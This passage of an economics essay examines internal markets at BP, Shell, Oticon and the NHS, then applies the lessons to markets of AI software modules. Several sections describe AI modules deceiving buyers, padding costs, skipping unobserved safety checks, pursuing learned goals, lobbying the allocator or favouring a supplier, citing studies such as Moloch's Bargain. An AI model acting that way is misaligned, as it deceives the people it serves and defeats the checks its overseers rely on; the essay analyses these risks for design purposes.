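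They concluded that the market mainly made managers aware of ways to save money, and that its prices gave them little incentive. Every reduction made economic sense even without income from selling permits, so a campaign to find wasted gas might have achieved much of the same result.

The incentive was weak partly because units didn't spend their own budgets on permits. Instead, a unit's emissions counted toward its manager's performance score, which influenced pay. Nicholls reports in *Oil firms learn trading lessons* that BP avoided real payments because tax authorities might have seen them as a way to move profits between countries.

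Prices therefore only partly reflected costs. In 2000, units traded only about 3.5 percent of the permits, at an average of $7.60 per tonne of carbon dioxide. BP then cut each unit's allowance to 91 percent of its 1998 emissions, and the average price in 2001 rose to $39.63. That year, 26 units that BP had expected to trade did not, and nine of them exceeded their limits. Mark Akhurst, BP's climate change manager, told Nicholls that real price discovery was impossible without real money, but that BP would have taken longer to reach its target without trading.

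BP's central team also used the first year's trades to learn which units could cut emissions cheaply, and gave those units tougher limits. This helped BP meet its target, but it could have taught managers to hide cheap reductions, a problem economists call the ratchet effect. If a unit sells 10,000 spare permits this year and receives 10,000 fewer next year, it would have been better off not revealing that it could spare them. The market may have closed too soon for managers to start hiding reductions.

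BP suspended trading at the end of 2001 and never resumed it, so the permits that units had saved became worthless. Victor and House expected managers to be disappointed, but everyone they interviewed thought that most units were relieved.

Shell ran a similar but voluntary market with about 30 units. Many traded as groups, which left only seven active traders. Halfway through, some units persuaded the company to give them extra permits because their emissions had risen unexpectedly. According to David Hone, the Shell vice president responsible for climate change, the other units then saw that they could get more permits by going back to "the government".

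### Oticon's market for projects

The Danish hearing-aid maker Oticon tried to organize its staff as a market. Its share of the world market had fallen from 15 percent in 1979 to 7 percent in 1987. In 1991 Lars Kolind, its chief executive, abolished the departments at its headquarters and introduced what he called the "spaghetti organization". It worked as follows:

1. Any employee could propose a project. A committee of Kolind and three other managers approved it if it fitted Oticon's business and promised a positive return over three years at a discount rate of 30 percent.
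2. The project leader advertised for staff on an electronic bulletin board, and employees chose which projects to join.
3. Project leaders negotiated their staff's salaries. Oticon linked pay to performance and invited employees to buy shares.

Projects at Oticon competed for people, but the company had no transfer prices. An engineer who left one project for another didn't have to compensate the first project, and no price rose when too many projects wanted the same engineer.

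Oticon's early results were impressive. The company halved the time it took to develop a product and revived work on in-the-ear hearing aids that had begun in 1979 and then stalled. Its revenue grew from 477 million kroner in 1991 to 1,087 million in 1996, and the profit margin rose from 1.8 to 12.8 percent.

There were problems too. Nobody recorded how much time people spent on each project, so employees signed up for more work than they could do. Project leaders took staff from one another and couldn't be sure of having enough people to finish. Some teams also kept useful knowledge to themselves because they were competing with other projects for resources.

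Foss thinks the most damaging problem was that the committee often stopped projects or changed their staff after approving them. Suppose a team would earn a bonus of 100 for finishing a project, and its members would not do the work for less than 70. If the committee cancels 40 percent of projects, the expected bonus is only 60, so the effort isn't worthwhile. At a 1995 meeting called "Take shots at top management!", employees complained that managers talked about freedom but interrupted projects in seemingly arbitrary ways.

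Mises had raised a similar objection to socialist plans for letting managers act as if they were in a market. Managers have little reason to make long-term investments if planners can always overrule them. The economist Oliver Williamson argued that a firm can't credibly promise to intervene only for good reasons, because no court would enforce the promise. Foss thought this went too far, since managers may keep such a promise to protect their reputations.

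From 1996, Oticon brought back layers of management, closed the electronic job market and adopted a policy of finishing the projects it approved. An employee's contribution to sharing knowledge became the most important factor in pay rises. The company continued to do well, and in 1999 its revenue reached 1,884 million kroner and its profit margin 17.9 percent.

Oticon therefore prospered both with and without its radical market, so one company's accounts can't show which arrangement was better. Foss relied mainly on published descriptions and two interviews, and acknowledged that several smaller problems may have added up. Limiting the number of projects each person could join might have solved the staffing problem without a reorganization. The employees' complaints are stronger evidence that an internal market causes frustration when managers keep overruling it.

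The American retailer Sears is a less useful case. Under its chairman, Eddie Lampert, Sears Holdings announced that it would reorganize into more autonomous units, with separate ones for selling goods such as appliances and clothing, managing brands, running online sales, owning property and supporting the other units. The company then declined badly. Wahba (2016) put its total net loss since 2010 at more than $8 billion, and Fortune (2019) reported that its share of the American appliance market had fallen from a peak of 41 percent to about 13 percent. The autonomous units didn't save Sears, but it also faced strong competition and an industry-wide slump, so its losses aren't evidence enough that the units caused the decline.

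### Shorter waits and more deaths in English hospitals

England's National Health Service (NHS) provides better evidence because it introduced an internal market across many hospitals at once. From 1991, hospitals competed for annual contracts from the public bodies and doctors that bought care for patients. Hospitals could set their own prices, and buyers had little information about the quality of treatment.

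Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and quality*, compared hospitals that faced different amounts of competition over the 1990s, measuring quality by the share of heart-attack patients who died. Where competition was stronger, waiting times fell but more of these patients died. Propper and colleagues concluded that hospitals had reduced the quality that buyers couldn't observe in order to shorten waits, which buyers could observe.

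The timing supports this explanation. The government promoted competition until 1995, played it down from 1996 and discouraged it after 1997. In the working-paper version, Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2003) found that the difference in death rates between the most and least competitive areas was greatest around 1995. Over the whole period, the extra deaths associated with competition outnumbered the lives saved by better medical technology.

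The working paper also acknowledges that competition might have raised quality overall. A person having a heart attack can't shop around for a hospital, so a hospital loses little business by treating such patients badly. Hospitals may have put more effort into planned operations, where buyers could more easily go elsewhere. The higher death rate therefore shows only that one kind of care got worse.

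From 2006, the government kept competition between hospitals but gave patients more choice and fixed prices, so hospitals couldn't attract patients by being cheaper. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (2011) found that heart-attack deaths fell faster in more competitive areas after the reforms. In *Healthcare competition saves lives*, Propper concluded that competition helps when prices are fixed but not when hospitals bargain over both price and quality.

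This is plausible, but the evidence for the 2006 reform is less clear than it looked. *Patient choice and the effects of hospital market structure on mortality* examined deaths between 2002 and 2011. Hospitals with more rivals started with higher death rates from heart attacks, but the difference was already shrinking before the reform. Something other than the reform may therefore have caused at least part of the improvement.

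### Why stronger pay can make work worse

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained results like these with their multitask model of 1991. In a simple version, a worker spends *m* hours on a task that the employer can measure and *u* hours on one that it can't. The pay is

*w* = *a* + *bm*

where *a* is a fixed wage and *b* is a bonus for each hour of measured work. How tiring the job is depends only on the total hours, *m* + *u*.

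A worker who moves an hour from the unmeasured task to the measured one gets no more tired but earns *b* more. Even a small bonus therefore gives the worker a reason to abandon the unmeasured task completely.

Suppose the work is worth *m* × *u* to the employer, where *m* and *u* are the hours spent on the measured and unmeasured tasks, so both tasks are essential. With a fixed wage, the worker is willing to put in 8 hours and has no reason to prefer either task. The employer asks for 4 hours on each and gets work worth 16. With a bonus, the worker puts in 10 hours, but all on the measured task, so the work is worth nothing.

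People aren't usually this extreme. Doctors care about their patients, and most hospitals in competitive areas presumably tried to treat heart attacks well. But a hospital had to divide its nurses between planned operations and emergencies, and the contracts rewarded it for moving some nurses away from emergencies to planned operations.

An employer can deal with this by measuring the neglected task, or by giving the two tasks to different workers and paying the bonus only to the one whose work it can measure. Splitting the tasks doesn't help when they are two aspects of the same work, as with speed and care in surgery. The employer may then do best to set *b* at zero and rely on instructions.

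This is one reason why firms often keep their internal incentives weak on purpose. If a delivery company pays its drivers per parcel, they may neglect its vans. A customer takes less risk in paying an independent driver per parcel, because a driver who owns the van bears the cost of neglecting it. An employee on a fixed wage has less reason to hurry but also less reason to skip an oil change.

Oticon also later weakened the competition between projects in its internal market. The market had rewarded projects for their own success, so some teams stopped helping others. A firm that uses strong market incentives internally may therefore lose some of the cooperation that makes a firm useful.

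### How big a job has to be to justify a trade

The cost of trading is another reason firms don't run everything through markets. In 1937, Coase asked why firms exist, a question that influenced the agoric papers. He answered that using prices is expensive, because buyers and sellers must find each other, discover prices and negotiate contracts. Employees instead accept a general agreement to follow instructions, so a manager can change their work without a new contract each time.

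On this account, a firm should grow until organizing one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market. Growth is limited because managers make more mistakes as they have more to coordinate.

*Markets and Computation* applies this reasoning to programs and describes three scales. For the smallest jobs, even simple accounting adds too much overhead. For medium-sized jobs, accounts are worth keeping because they help with planning, but negotiation still adds too much overhead. For the largest jobs, negotiation is worthwhile too.

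For example, suppose that keeping accounts for a job costs 0.1 tokens and improves planning enough to save 2 percent of the job's value. Full negotiation costs 2 tokens, including the accounts, and saves 6 percent. The net gains are then:

| Value of the job | Accounts only | Full negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | −0.06 | −1.88 |
| 20 tokens | 0.30 | −0.80 |
| 100 tokens | 1.90 | 4.00 |

In this example, keeping accounts is worthwhile for jobs worth more than 5 tokens, and negotiation becomes the better choice above 47.5 tokens. A company with many jobs worth 20 tokens should therefore record their costs and let an orchestrator assign them.

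Small jobs can also be grouped. Miller and Drexler expected small objects to join into "firms" with simple, low-overhead rules for dividing their income. A company could organize its AI agents this way, with an orchestrator running each team of ten and the teams trading with one another. The savings in the table are invented, however, so a company would have to measure its own before deciding which work to coordinate through trade.

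### What changes when the divisions are software

A module is much easier to copy than a factory. If the upstream division is a module, the company can clone it and have the copies compete, as in Chang and colleagues' auctions. Provided the copies don't collude, this competition can push the transfer price from $60 down toward $20, removing the double mark-up without headquarters having to find out the true cost.

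A company can accept zero profit from its own modules, but a module that makes no profit can't recover the cost of an improvement. The company then has to decide which improvements to fund, as headquarters would have to with the $300 machine.

Accounting takes little work because a computer can automatically record each module's processor time and tokens. Negotiation can also take little compute if the bidders are simple programs. If it used 0.2 tokens instead of 2 in the earlier example, it would be worthwhile for any job worth more than about 3.3 tokens, and there would no longer be any jobs for which only accounts make sense. Language models need more compute to bid, and Liu and colleagues' agents went bankrupt when their tasks were too small to cover the cost of bidding.

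Some waste can stay hidden even when usage is easy to record. A meter can show that a module used 40 tokens on a job, but not whether it could have done the job with 20. A division manager might similarly pad costs. But the company can reset a copy of the module to its state before the job and rerun it with a limit of 20 tokens. If the copy does equally good work, the company has evidence of padding, which it could rarely get from a human division.

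A meter also leaves out the value of any work that the module displaces. The price must include that value, just as the $50 transfer price included the lost sale.

The company may find it easier to keep its promises to modules than Oticon found it to keep its promises to employees, because software can make a rule impossible to break, as Miller and Drexler argued about theft. A scheduler could guarantee that a module keeps a processor for the ten hours it has bought. But the company can still rewrite the scheduler, and it would probably want to if a customer's website failed in the eighth hour. If the company had to pay the module for its lost work, it could still interrupt the module but would have to consider the cost.

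Obedient modules won't become frustrated when the company interrupts them, but modules that learn from their income may change their behavior. If the company often cancels long jobs without paying for them, training will favor modules that choose short ones. The company can undo this by resetting a module to an earlier version, but if the payments stay the same, the module will probably learn the habit again.

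Hold-up also remains a problem, especially when outside firms supply some of the modules. Suppose a firm spends 300 tokens adapting its search module to one customer's database, expecting to earn 500 from the work. Once the firm finishes, the customer can offer only 200, and the firm will accept if the adapted module is useless elsewhere. A firm that expects this won't adapt the module. A contract signed in advance can help, but it is hard to write if neither side knows how the database will change. A company that owns both modules can order the adaptation and pay for it.

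Unmeasured quality is probably the most serious problem that carries over from firms to software. Inspection helps because a company can rerun and check a module's work in ways that would be too expensive with people, but it must catch enough bad work. If skipping a safety check saves a module 2 tokens and the company inspects one job in 20, the fine must be more than 40 tokens to deter skipping. If an inspection detects a skipped check only half the time, the fine must be more than 80. A module with only 50 tokens can't pay that much, so the company would have to inspect more than 8 percent of its jobs.

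## Would prices keep the modules' goals in line?

A large enough fine can stop a module from skipping a safety check, but the module will skip it again once the fine no longer applies. A company may be content with that, since it only needs good work. How far it can rely on prices depends on what its modules would do if nobody charged or checked them, which in turn depends on where their goals come from.

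### Where divergent goals come from

Training can give a module a goal before it makes its first trade. If developers reward a search module for finding many sources, it may keep collecting sources long after the module that requested them has enough.

A module can also learn from the market itself to pursue income. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. For each product, a model wrote two sales pitches, 20 simulated customers chose between them, and the model then trained on the more popular one. The models became more deceptive despite instructions to stay truthful.

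After training, Llama's pitches beat those of its untrained version in about 56 percent of contests. The share of pitches containing misrepresentations rose from 2.28 percent to 2.41 or 2.60 percent, depending on the training method. Qwen's rate of disinformation in social media posts almost tripled under one method, from 1.66 to 4.79 percent, while Llama's fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent. Harmful behavior became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons, though most posts and pitches still contained no false claims.

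One result doesn't fit the idea that the models lied because lying won customers. Under one training method, Qwen's misrepresentations rose from 0.91 to 1.43 percent of pitches while its success with customers barely changed. Perhaps the models picked up only a habit of exaggerating, not a goal of earning money.

Selection can have a similar effect even if no module learns. In the earlier bug-report example, the module that marked reports as duplicates multiplied because it was profitable, so a growing share of the modules closed reports unread.

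Goals may diverge very little in a system made of copies of one model. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues note in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that using copies reduces misalignment within a group of agents. If the copies also don't learn from their separate incomes, they have little to disagree about, and prices only have to give them information. But copies can share a goal that differs from the company's, and comparing the copies wouldn't reveal the difference.

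Copies may also have less information to exchange. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) describes markets in which ten language-model agents bet on the answers to 50 questions. The agents tended to be right or wrong together. Ten estimates whose errors have a correlation of ρ are about as informative as 10/(1 + 9ρ) independent ones, which is only 1.4 when ρ is 0.70. A price set by such agents therefore adds little to the judgment of one of them, although each may still have information about its own job that the others lack.

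### The case for relying on prices

Miller and Drexler saw no moral reason to give simple programs freedom, so they argued for it on the basis of its results. *Markets and Computation* argues that a producer adds value, as the rest of the system judges it, whenever its product sells for more than its inputs cost. A module can follow that rule whatever goal it uses the money for.

The search module whose goal is to collect sources needs processor time, which costs tokens. Other modules will pay it only for answers they can use, so it has to spend most of its time answering their queries. The company doesn't have to discover the module's goal or train it away, and the other modules don't have to share it.

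The accounts also limit how long such a module can waste resources. If it uses 60 tokens of processor time a day and earns 40, people can see that it loses 20 a day even if nobody understands why. With 50 tokens in savings, it can continue for at most two and a half days, whereas a scheduler that accepted its requests at face value might keep it running indefinitely.

Prices also help because an operator can see trades more easily than goals. *Distributional AGI Safety* argues that a system of many agents may be easier to govern than a single powerful AI, because the operator can regulate visible transactions instead of aligning an opaque mind. The operator can record every payment, slow down agents that trade unusually fast, and stop the market if something goes wrong. This seems the best argument for prices, because it applies even when nobody knows what a module is trying to do.

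A budget limits how much machine time a module can use, but it doesn't prevent harm that takes little machine time. A command that costs a hundredth of a token can delete a customer's records, so the company also has to limit the module's access.

### Conduct can change while goals stay the same

The search module answers queries because it needs tokens. If the company gave it a day of free processor time, it would probably spend it collecting sources. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish alignment with human values from alignment with market rewards. They warn that advanced agents may use deception to get a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

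Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, tested whether good market rules could make up for selfish goals. Their GPT-5.1 agents played four sellers competing for four customers. Each customer was equally likely to have a big problem or a small one, and only the sellers could tell which. A thorough treatment cost the seller 6 and solved either problem, while a cheap one cost 2 and solved only the small one. A solution was worth 10 to the customer, who could instead stay out of the market and receive 1.6.

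If sellers can provide the cheap treatment and bill for the thorough one, economic theory predicts that selfish sellers always will. Competition then pushes the price down to 3. At that price, the customer has an even chance of a solution and gains 2 on average, and the seller gains 1.

Theory predicts a much better result if customers can verify which treatment they received. A seller that charges 7 for the thorough treatment and 3 for the cheap one earns 1 either way, so it has no reason to choose the wrong one. Customers gain an average of 5 from such sellers, so they should prefer them. The total gain across the four sellers and four customers doubles from 12 to 24 without any change to their goals.

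The language models didn't behave this way. Customers looked for low prices and ignored the difference between price and cost, so sellers had little reason to make the two profit margins equal. Over 16 rounds, most customers learned to enter the market, but sellers with default or selfish instructions kept trying to cheat them. When customers could verify the treatment, the results were no better than with no rules. Letting customers recognize sellers from earlier rounds had small and inconsistent effects.

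Changing the sellers' goals worked much better. In single-round markets, sellers told to value fairness or overall efficiency almost never cheated. They still rarely cheated in the longer markets, although those told to value fairness often provided the thorough treatment when the cheap one would have been enough. A rule that made sellers liable for solving the problem also brought all the customers into the market, but sellers could still overcharge.

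These results are good evidence that goals matter where buyers can't judge the work. But they come from one model, and the goals were written instructions, which a company can replace in seconds. A goal that a module learned in training is much harder to replace.

Markets may also favor modules with better goals if buyers can see those goals. In Erlei (2025), *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, human sellers could hand their decisions to a language model and choose its objective. When customers could see the objective, sellers who chose one that considered other people won business from selfish sellers. The efficiency gains disappeared when the objective was hidden. A company can likewise read a module's written instructions, but they may not reliably show what the module learned in training.

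### Effects that nobody pays for

*Markets and Computation* claims that activity inside a computer need not cause pollution or affect objects that haven't agreed to it. That may be true of objects that keep all their data private, but AI modules often share resources. *Distributional AGI Safety* gives the example of a database that many agents search. An agent that fills it with near-duplicate entries makes the other agents' searches slower and less accurate.

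Suppose a module can save 1 token by storing its rough notes without tidying them, but each of the system's 200 modules then spends an extra 0.05 tokens on searching. The system spends 10 extra tokens on searching, but the module bears only 0.05 of them, so it leaves the notes untidy. A module whose goals included helping the others with their work would tidy the notes without being paid to.

The paper proposes a fee for adding text to the database, which would be higher for text more similar to what is already there. This is a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm an action does to others. In the example, a fee of 10 tokens would make the module tidy its notes. But someone has to notice the harm and estimate its size before the fee can work. The paper acknowledges that duplicates are sometimes useful and that each kind of problem would need its own way of estimating the value of information.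 The company therefore has to judge each side effect centrally, which is the sort of work a market was supposed to reduce.

Buyers also pay only for what they can check, as the multitask model of bonuses predicts. Suppose two coding modules can do the same job at a cost of 10 tokens each, but one spends 2 more on a safety test that the buyer can't observe. That module loses the contract if it charges 12 tokens, and loses 2 tokens on the job if it charges 10. *Distributional AGI Safety* suggests certificates that would let safer agents charge more, but notes that the costs and risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance.

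*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies this argument to the whole economy. It uses the term "Trojan Horse" externality for the build-up of unverified risk and of work that only appears useful. Firms keep the savings from working fast, while other people bear much of the risk. Inside a single company, the owner bears more of that risk and so has a stronger reason to pay for checks, but still has to work out which ones are worth the money.

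### Profit as a budget for other goals

If a goal takes resources, a module can pursue it only with what it has left after paying for its work, which in a market is its profit. Suppose the search module spends 4 tokens answering each query, handles 100 queries a day, and can collect one unwanted source for 2 tokens.

| Competition | Price per query | Daily profit | Unwanted sources per day |
|---|---|---|---|
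| No rival | 7 | 300 | 150 |
| A rival with costs of 5 | 5 | 100 | 50 |
| An exact clone | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Fierce competition therefore leaves the module little profit to spend on its private goal, even if nobody has noticed that goal. This is an inference from how auctions divide profit. Chang and colleagues and Gemp and colleagues studied auctions among modules that pursued only profit, so their work didn't test it.

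But self-interested modules won't join a market that offers no profit. Gemp and colleagues raised this objection to exact clones and call it the participation barrier. Taking part is also risky, because a module may pay for its computation and then fail to sell the result. If an outside firm needs an extra 0.5 tokens per query to accept that risk, the price can't fall below 4.5. The extra payment that persuades the module to join then gives it 50 tokens a day to spend on its other goal, enough for 25 unwanted sources.

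A company can avoid this problem by compelling its own modules to take part without a profit. It can also take back their savings at the end of each day, or restrict what tokens buy. Agents in Economy of Minds can spend their wealth only on bids and the charge for staying in the population, although wealthier agents are also copied more. These measures don't work on another firm's modules, because that firm can withdraw them.

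Forcing a module to take part doesn't guarantee that it works well. A module that makes no profit could still hide the cost of collecting sources in its running costs. A clone could undercut it by charging only for the query, but if both modules prefer collecting sources to winning contracts, the extra cost will look like a normal part of the job.

Some goals also need no extra resources. A report-writing module that favors one supplier's products can recommend them without spending more. It may even accept less money than its rivals to do so. If honest modules need 10 tokens to cover their costs and the biased one offers to work for 9, the biased one wins. Unless its costs are lower, it will eventually run out of money, but the supplier could make up the loss. In that case, competition has selected the module because of its divergent goal. The margin argument therefore works best for goals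 that compete with the job for resources, and badly for goals a module can pursue by doing the job in a particular way.

### A market need not have one goal of its own

So far the question has been whether each module's goals match the company's. A market may not have a goal, so it is less obvious what aligning the whole market would mean.

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, and a system with one always prefers the outcome with the higher number. A standard argument holds that any system without one can be exploited. If a system would pay to swap X for Y, Y for Z and Z for X, a trader could offer it those swaps repeatedly and collect a payment each time.

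*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) argues that markets generally have no utility function, even though they are very hard to exploit. Their choices depend on how wealth is distributed among the traders, which an outsider can't observe from prices alone.

Suppose a testing module spends all its tokens on testing and a documentation module spends all its tokens on writing. An hour of either costs 1 token, and the modules have 100 tokens between them. In January the testing module has 70 tokens, so the system does 70 hours of testing and 30 of writing. By June the documentation module has earned more and holds 70 tokens, so the system does 30 hours of testing and 70 of writing, at the same prices. No single ranking of these two outcomes explains both choices. A trader still can't exploit the system through a series of trades that returns it to where it started with fewer tokens, because neither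 module accepts a trade that leaves it worse off.

Wentworth compared such a system to a committee in which every member has a veto. It may refuse to move from one outcome to another and also refuse to move back. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* points out that such a system can still miss a guaranteed gain. If it refuses to trade one mushroom for one pepper, and also refuses to trade one pepper for two mushrooms, it ends up with one mushroom fewer than if it had accepted both trades.

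Wentworth later decided that the argument was wrong because it ignored contracts. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) uses an example about pizza toppings that works equally well for two modules sharing a machine. Offers of new layouts for the machine come at random, and both modules must agree before it changes to one.

| Layout | Value to testing module | Value to documentation module |
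|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 2 |

Both modules prefer C to A. But the testing module vetoes any move from A to B, and the documentation module vetoes any move from B to C, so the machine can't get from A to C by way of B.

The modules can do better by agreeing in advance to give up these vetoes. A lottery determines whether each promise takes effect, with the odds set so that the machine ends up in B as often as before. It ends up in C more often and in A less often, which benefits both modules. Whatever the outcome of the lottery, the pair then acts like a single system with a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell concluded that groups of such agents have an incentive to keep signing contracts until they act as a single agent.

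This requires modules that look ahead and roughly agree about which offers are coming, as Wentworth and Lorell acknowledged. The modules in the auction chains described earlier consider only the current sale, so they would have no reason to sign. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, also proved that an agent with an incomplete ranking can avoid such losses without completing it, by planning ahead and rejecting any plan that is strictly worse than another available one. But the proof concerns a single agent that follows one planning rule, and separate modules would first have to agree to follow that rule.

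On Wentworth's first account, the market has no goal that a company could compare with its own. The company can instead check each module's goals, or what the market does under the current distribution of wealth. A market that passes its tests may later behave differently as wealth shifts between modules, even if no module has changed. The company should therefore watch the modules' balances and be ready to adjust them.

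If the modules do merge their goals through contracts, the market can become more consistent without becoming any better aligned with the company's interests. The combined goal will reflect what the modules value and how well each can bargain. It will reflect the company's interests only if the modules already value them or the company takes part in the bargaining.

### Tests and proposals with language models

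*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) uses "economic alignment" to describe agents that keep a market stable and protect people from fraud. In one of its simulations, five firms run by the same language model sold an identical product for a year. Each buyer saw three randomly chosen firms and bought from the cheapest.

| Model | Firms that went bankrupt | Final price as a multiple of unit cost |
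|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 67% | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.94 |

The Gemini and GPT firms undercut each other until they were selling below cost, and the survivors then raised their prices. The Claude firms stayed in business under the same rules. These results come from only three runs per model, but they suggest that a market's behavior depends heavily on its participants. They don't show whether Claude had different goals or was better at setting prices.

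Removing profit margins can bankrupt suppliers. In the simulation, when buyers could compare all five firms, more than 65 percent of firms went bankrupt with every model, even when all the firms had instructions never to sell below cost. A company could keep its own modules running through such a price war, but outside suppliers would leave.

In the second simulation, one dishonest seller of used cars controlled several of the 12 seller accounts and replaced any whose reputation fell too low. With nine accounts, it took 10 to 17 percent of the market's revenue, depending on which model the buyers used. Karten and colleagues built the seller to be dishonest, so the result measures how well buyers detect fraud, not whether markets make sellers dishonest.

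They then trained a small Qwen model on both simulations. Its score for economic alignment rose from 0.47 to 0.79, compared with 0.60 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The score gives equal weight to stability, resistance to fraud, market survival and profit. These all measure conduct, so a module that kept prices steady because that was its goal would score the same as one that did so only because its training had rewarded it. The model also trained against fixed opponents, so it is unclear whether it would behave as well among agents that adapt to it.

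Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, claim that trading can make agents more truthful. Their procedure uses two copies of one model, a judge and an arguer:

1. The judge reads a claim and estimates the probability that it is true.
2. The arguer writes whatever argument it expects to change that estimate the most.
3. The judge reads the argument and gives a new estimate.
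4. The exchange ends after ten estimates, or earlier if the last three are within 0.2 of each other.

Gho and colleagues treat the estimate as a market price, but the two agents have no money and lose nothing by being wrong. The claimed accuracy gain of up to 10 percent is the average for seven Qwen models on questions about justice. Averages for the GPT models ranged from a loss of 1.0 percentage points to a gain of 2.7, and both of OpenAI's open-weight models did worse on four of the five tests.

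The improvement was measured against the judge's first answer, so some of it may have come from giving the model more time to think. A useful control would be a judge that reconsiders its answer the same number of times without an arguer. The tests also measured whether the final answer was correct, not whether an agent honestly reports what it believes. The arguer's task is to move the estimate, and a misleading argument may do that best. Gho and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed good faith and didn't test deceptive agents.

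*Virtual Agent Economies* reports no experiment. It proposes building "steerable" markets for AI agents, partly separated from the human economy so that a crash in one is less likely to spread to the other. Some of these markets would direct agents toward a public mission, such as dealing with climate change, by paying for progress on it.

Other markets would settle conflicts between the people the agents represent. Each person's agent would start with the same amount of currency and bid for shared resources, an idea that Tomašev and colleagues take from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. For example, one agent might pay 70 of its 100 credits for fast processing and keep 30, while another pays 40 for a dataset and keeps 60. The division passes Dworkin's "envy test" if neither person would rather have the other's purchase and remaining credits.

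Equal budgets may make the division fairer, although a more capable agent could still bid more skillfully. But the test assumes that each agent bids for what its user wants. If an agent bought something for its own purposes, equal budgets would not correct it. *Distributional AGI Safety*, which has several of the same authors, treats market design as only one of four layers of protection and says each agent must also be aligned individually.

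## Rent-seeking: how modules could profit without producing

A module can raise its income by producing more or by rent-seeking, which means competing for what the system already has. The amount wasted depends on how much effort the modules put into that competition.

### How much a contest can waste

Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, sets out the standard model of this waste, which the economist Gordon Tullock introduced. Suppose *n* modules compete for a prize worth *R*, and each module's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If a module spends *g* and its rivals together spend *H*, its expected profit is

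*Rg*/(*g* + *H*) − *g*

The module should keep adding effort until one more unit raises its expected prize by exactly one unit, which happens when *RH*/(*g* + *H*)² = 1. If all the modules are alike, *H* = (*n* − 1)*g*, so each spends

*g* = *R*(*n* − 1)/*n*²

and together they spend *R*(*n* − 1)/*n*. For a prize of 100 processor-hours, this gives:

| Modules | Each spends | Total spent | Expected profit of each |
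|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

If no module spent anything, each would have the same chance of winning and the system would save the hours. But a module that stopped while the others kept spending would get nothing. People in laboratory versions of the contest usually spend even more than the model predicts.

The number of contestants depends on how much modules could earn from productive work instead. If productive work earns a module 4 hours, modules will join the contest until there are five of them. If it earns only 1 hour, ten will join. A company that reduces the reward for useful work may therefore get more rent-seeking, even if the prize stays the same.

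The waste is smaller when the rivals are unequal. If the prize is worth 75 to one module and 25 to another, they spend about 19 in total. The waste also shrinks when effort has less influence on the result. In a more general version of the model, the chance of winning depends on *g* raised to a power ε. For values of ε up to 1, total spending is ε times the amount in the table, so ten modules waste 45 hours instead of 90 when ε is 0.5.

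The model fits modules that each write the orchestrator a long case for more processor time. Each module spends time writing its case whether it wins or loses, and the cases produce nothing else. The model fits a contest for the best bug fix less well, because the effort there goes into bug fixes. Corchón notes that a planner might subsidize that sort of contest but would stop a fight over a monopoly.

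An auction for processor time can follow the same formula without the same waste. Tycoon, the HP Labs system, gave each user a share of the machine equal to their share of the bids, so two users who each valued the machine at 100 credits would bid 25 each. Unlike the hours spent writing cases, those 50 credits aren't lost, because whoever receives them can spend them again.

### Lobbying the allocator

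In their chapter of *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (Alt and Shepsle, 1990), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts call the losses from lobbying inside an organization influence costs. These include the effort people put into swaying decisions for their own benefit, the bad decisions that sometimes result, and whatever the organization gives up to protect itself.

Milgrom and Roberts used these costs to explain why one giant firm can't do everything. In principle, it could leave its divisions alone and intervene only when that helped. But a manager with the power to make good interventions can also make bad ones, and a bad one often benefits somebody, who then has a reason to lobby for it. The firm can prevent the lobbying by taking the power away, but then it loses the good interventions too.

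An orchestrator that moves processors to whichever module submits the most persuasive request is in the same position. Modules that learn from their results will learn to submit more persuasive requests, whether or not their work is more urgent.

Milgrom's *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities and Efficient Organization Design* (1988) recommends limiting managers' discretion, especially over decisions that matter a lot to the people affected but little to the organization. By the same reasoning, if two copies of a module have equally useful jobs and only one can run at midday, the orchestrator should choose at random and refuse to consider arguments from either copy. Powell's *An Influence-Cost Model of Firm Boundaries and Organizational Practices* (2012) similarly argues that closed-door policies, flat pay and rigid rules can be sensible protection against lobbying, even though they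 look inefficient.

A market doesn't remove rent-seeking, because somebody still has to decide how many tokens each module receives. A module that can argue its way to a bigger budget can buy the hours of computer time it wants instead of lobbying for each one. When Shell gave extra emissions permits to business units that asked for them, the other units learned to ask too.

### Whether headquarters picks winners

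A company that owns several businesses has an internal market for capital, in which headquarters decides how much to invest in each business. Economists disagree about whether headquarters does this well.

Stein (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources*, argued that headquarters can allocate money well among a company's businesses. A chief executive may want to run a large company for selfish reasons, but for a given size will prefer a more valuable one. Money should therefore go to the businesses with the best prospects. In Stein's model, this may work better when the company keeps to a fairly narrow range of businesses.

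Scharfstein and Stein (2000), in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, showed how managers below the chief executive could undermine a firm's internal capital market. In their model, division managers split their time between running the division and improving their bargaining position. They can strengthen that position by looking for outside job offers, or by keeping accounts so obscure that a successor would struggle to take over.

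Managers of weak divisions have more reason to spend time bargaining because their productive work achieves less. Suppose an hour of productive work is worth 15 to the manager of a strong division and 5 to the manager of a weak one. If an hour of bargaining is worth 10 to either, only the weak division's manager will switch to bargaining.

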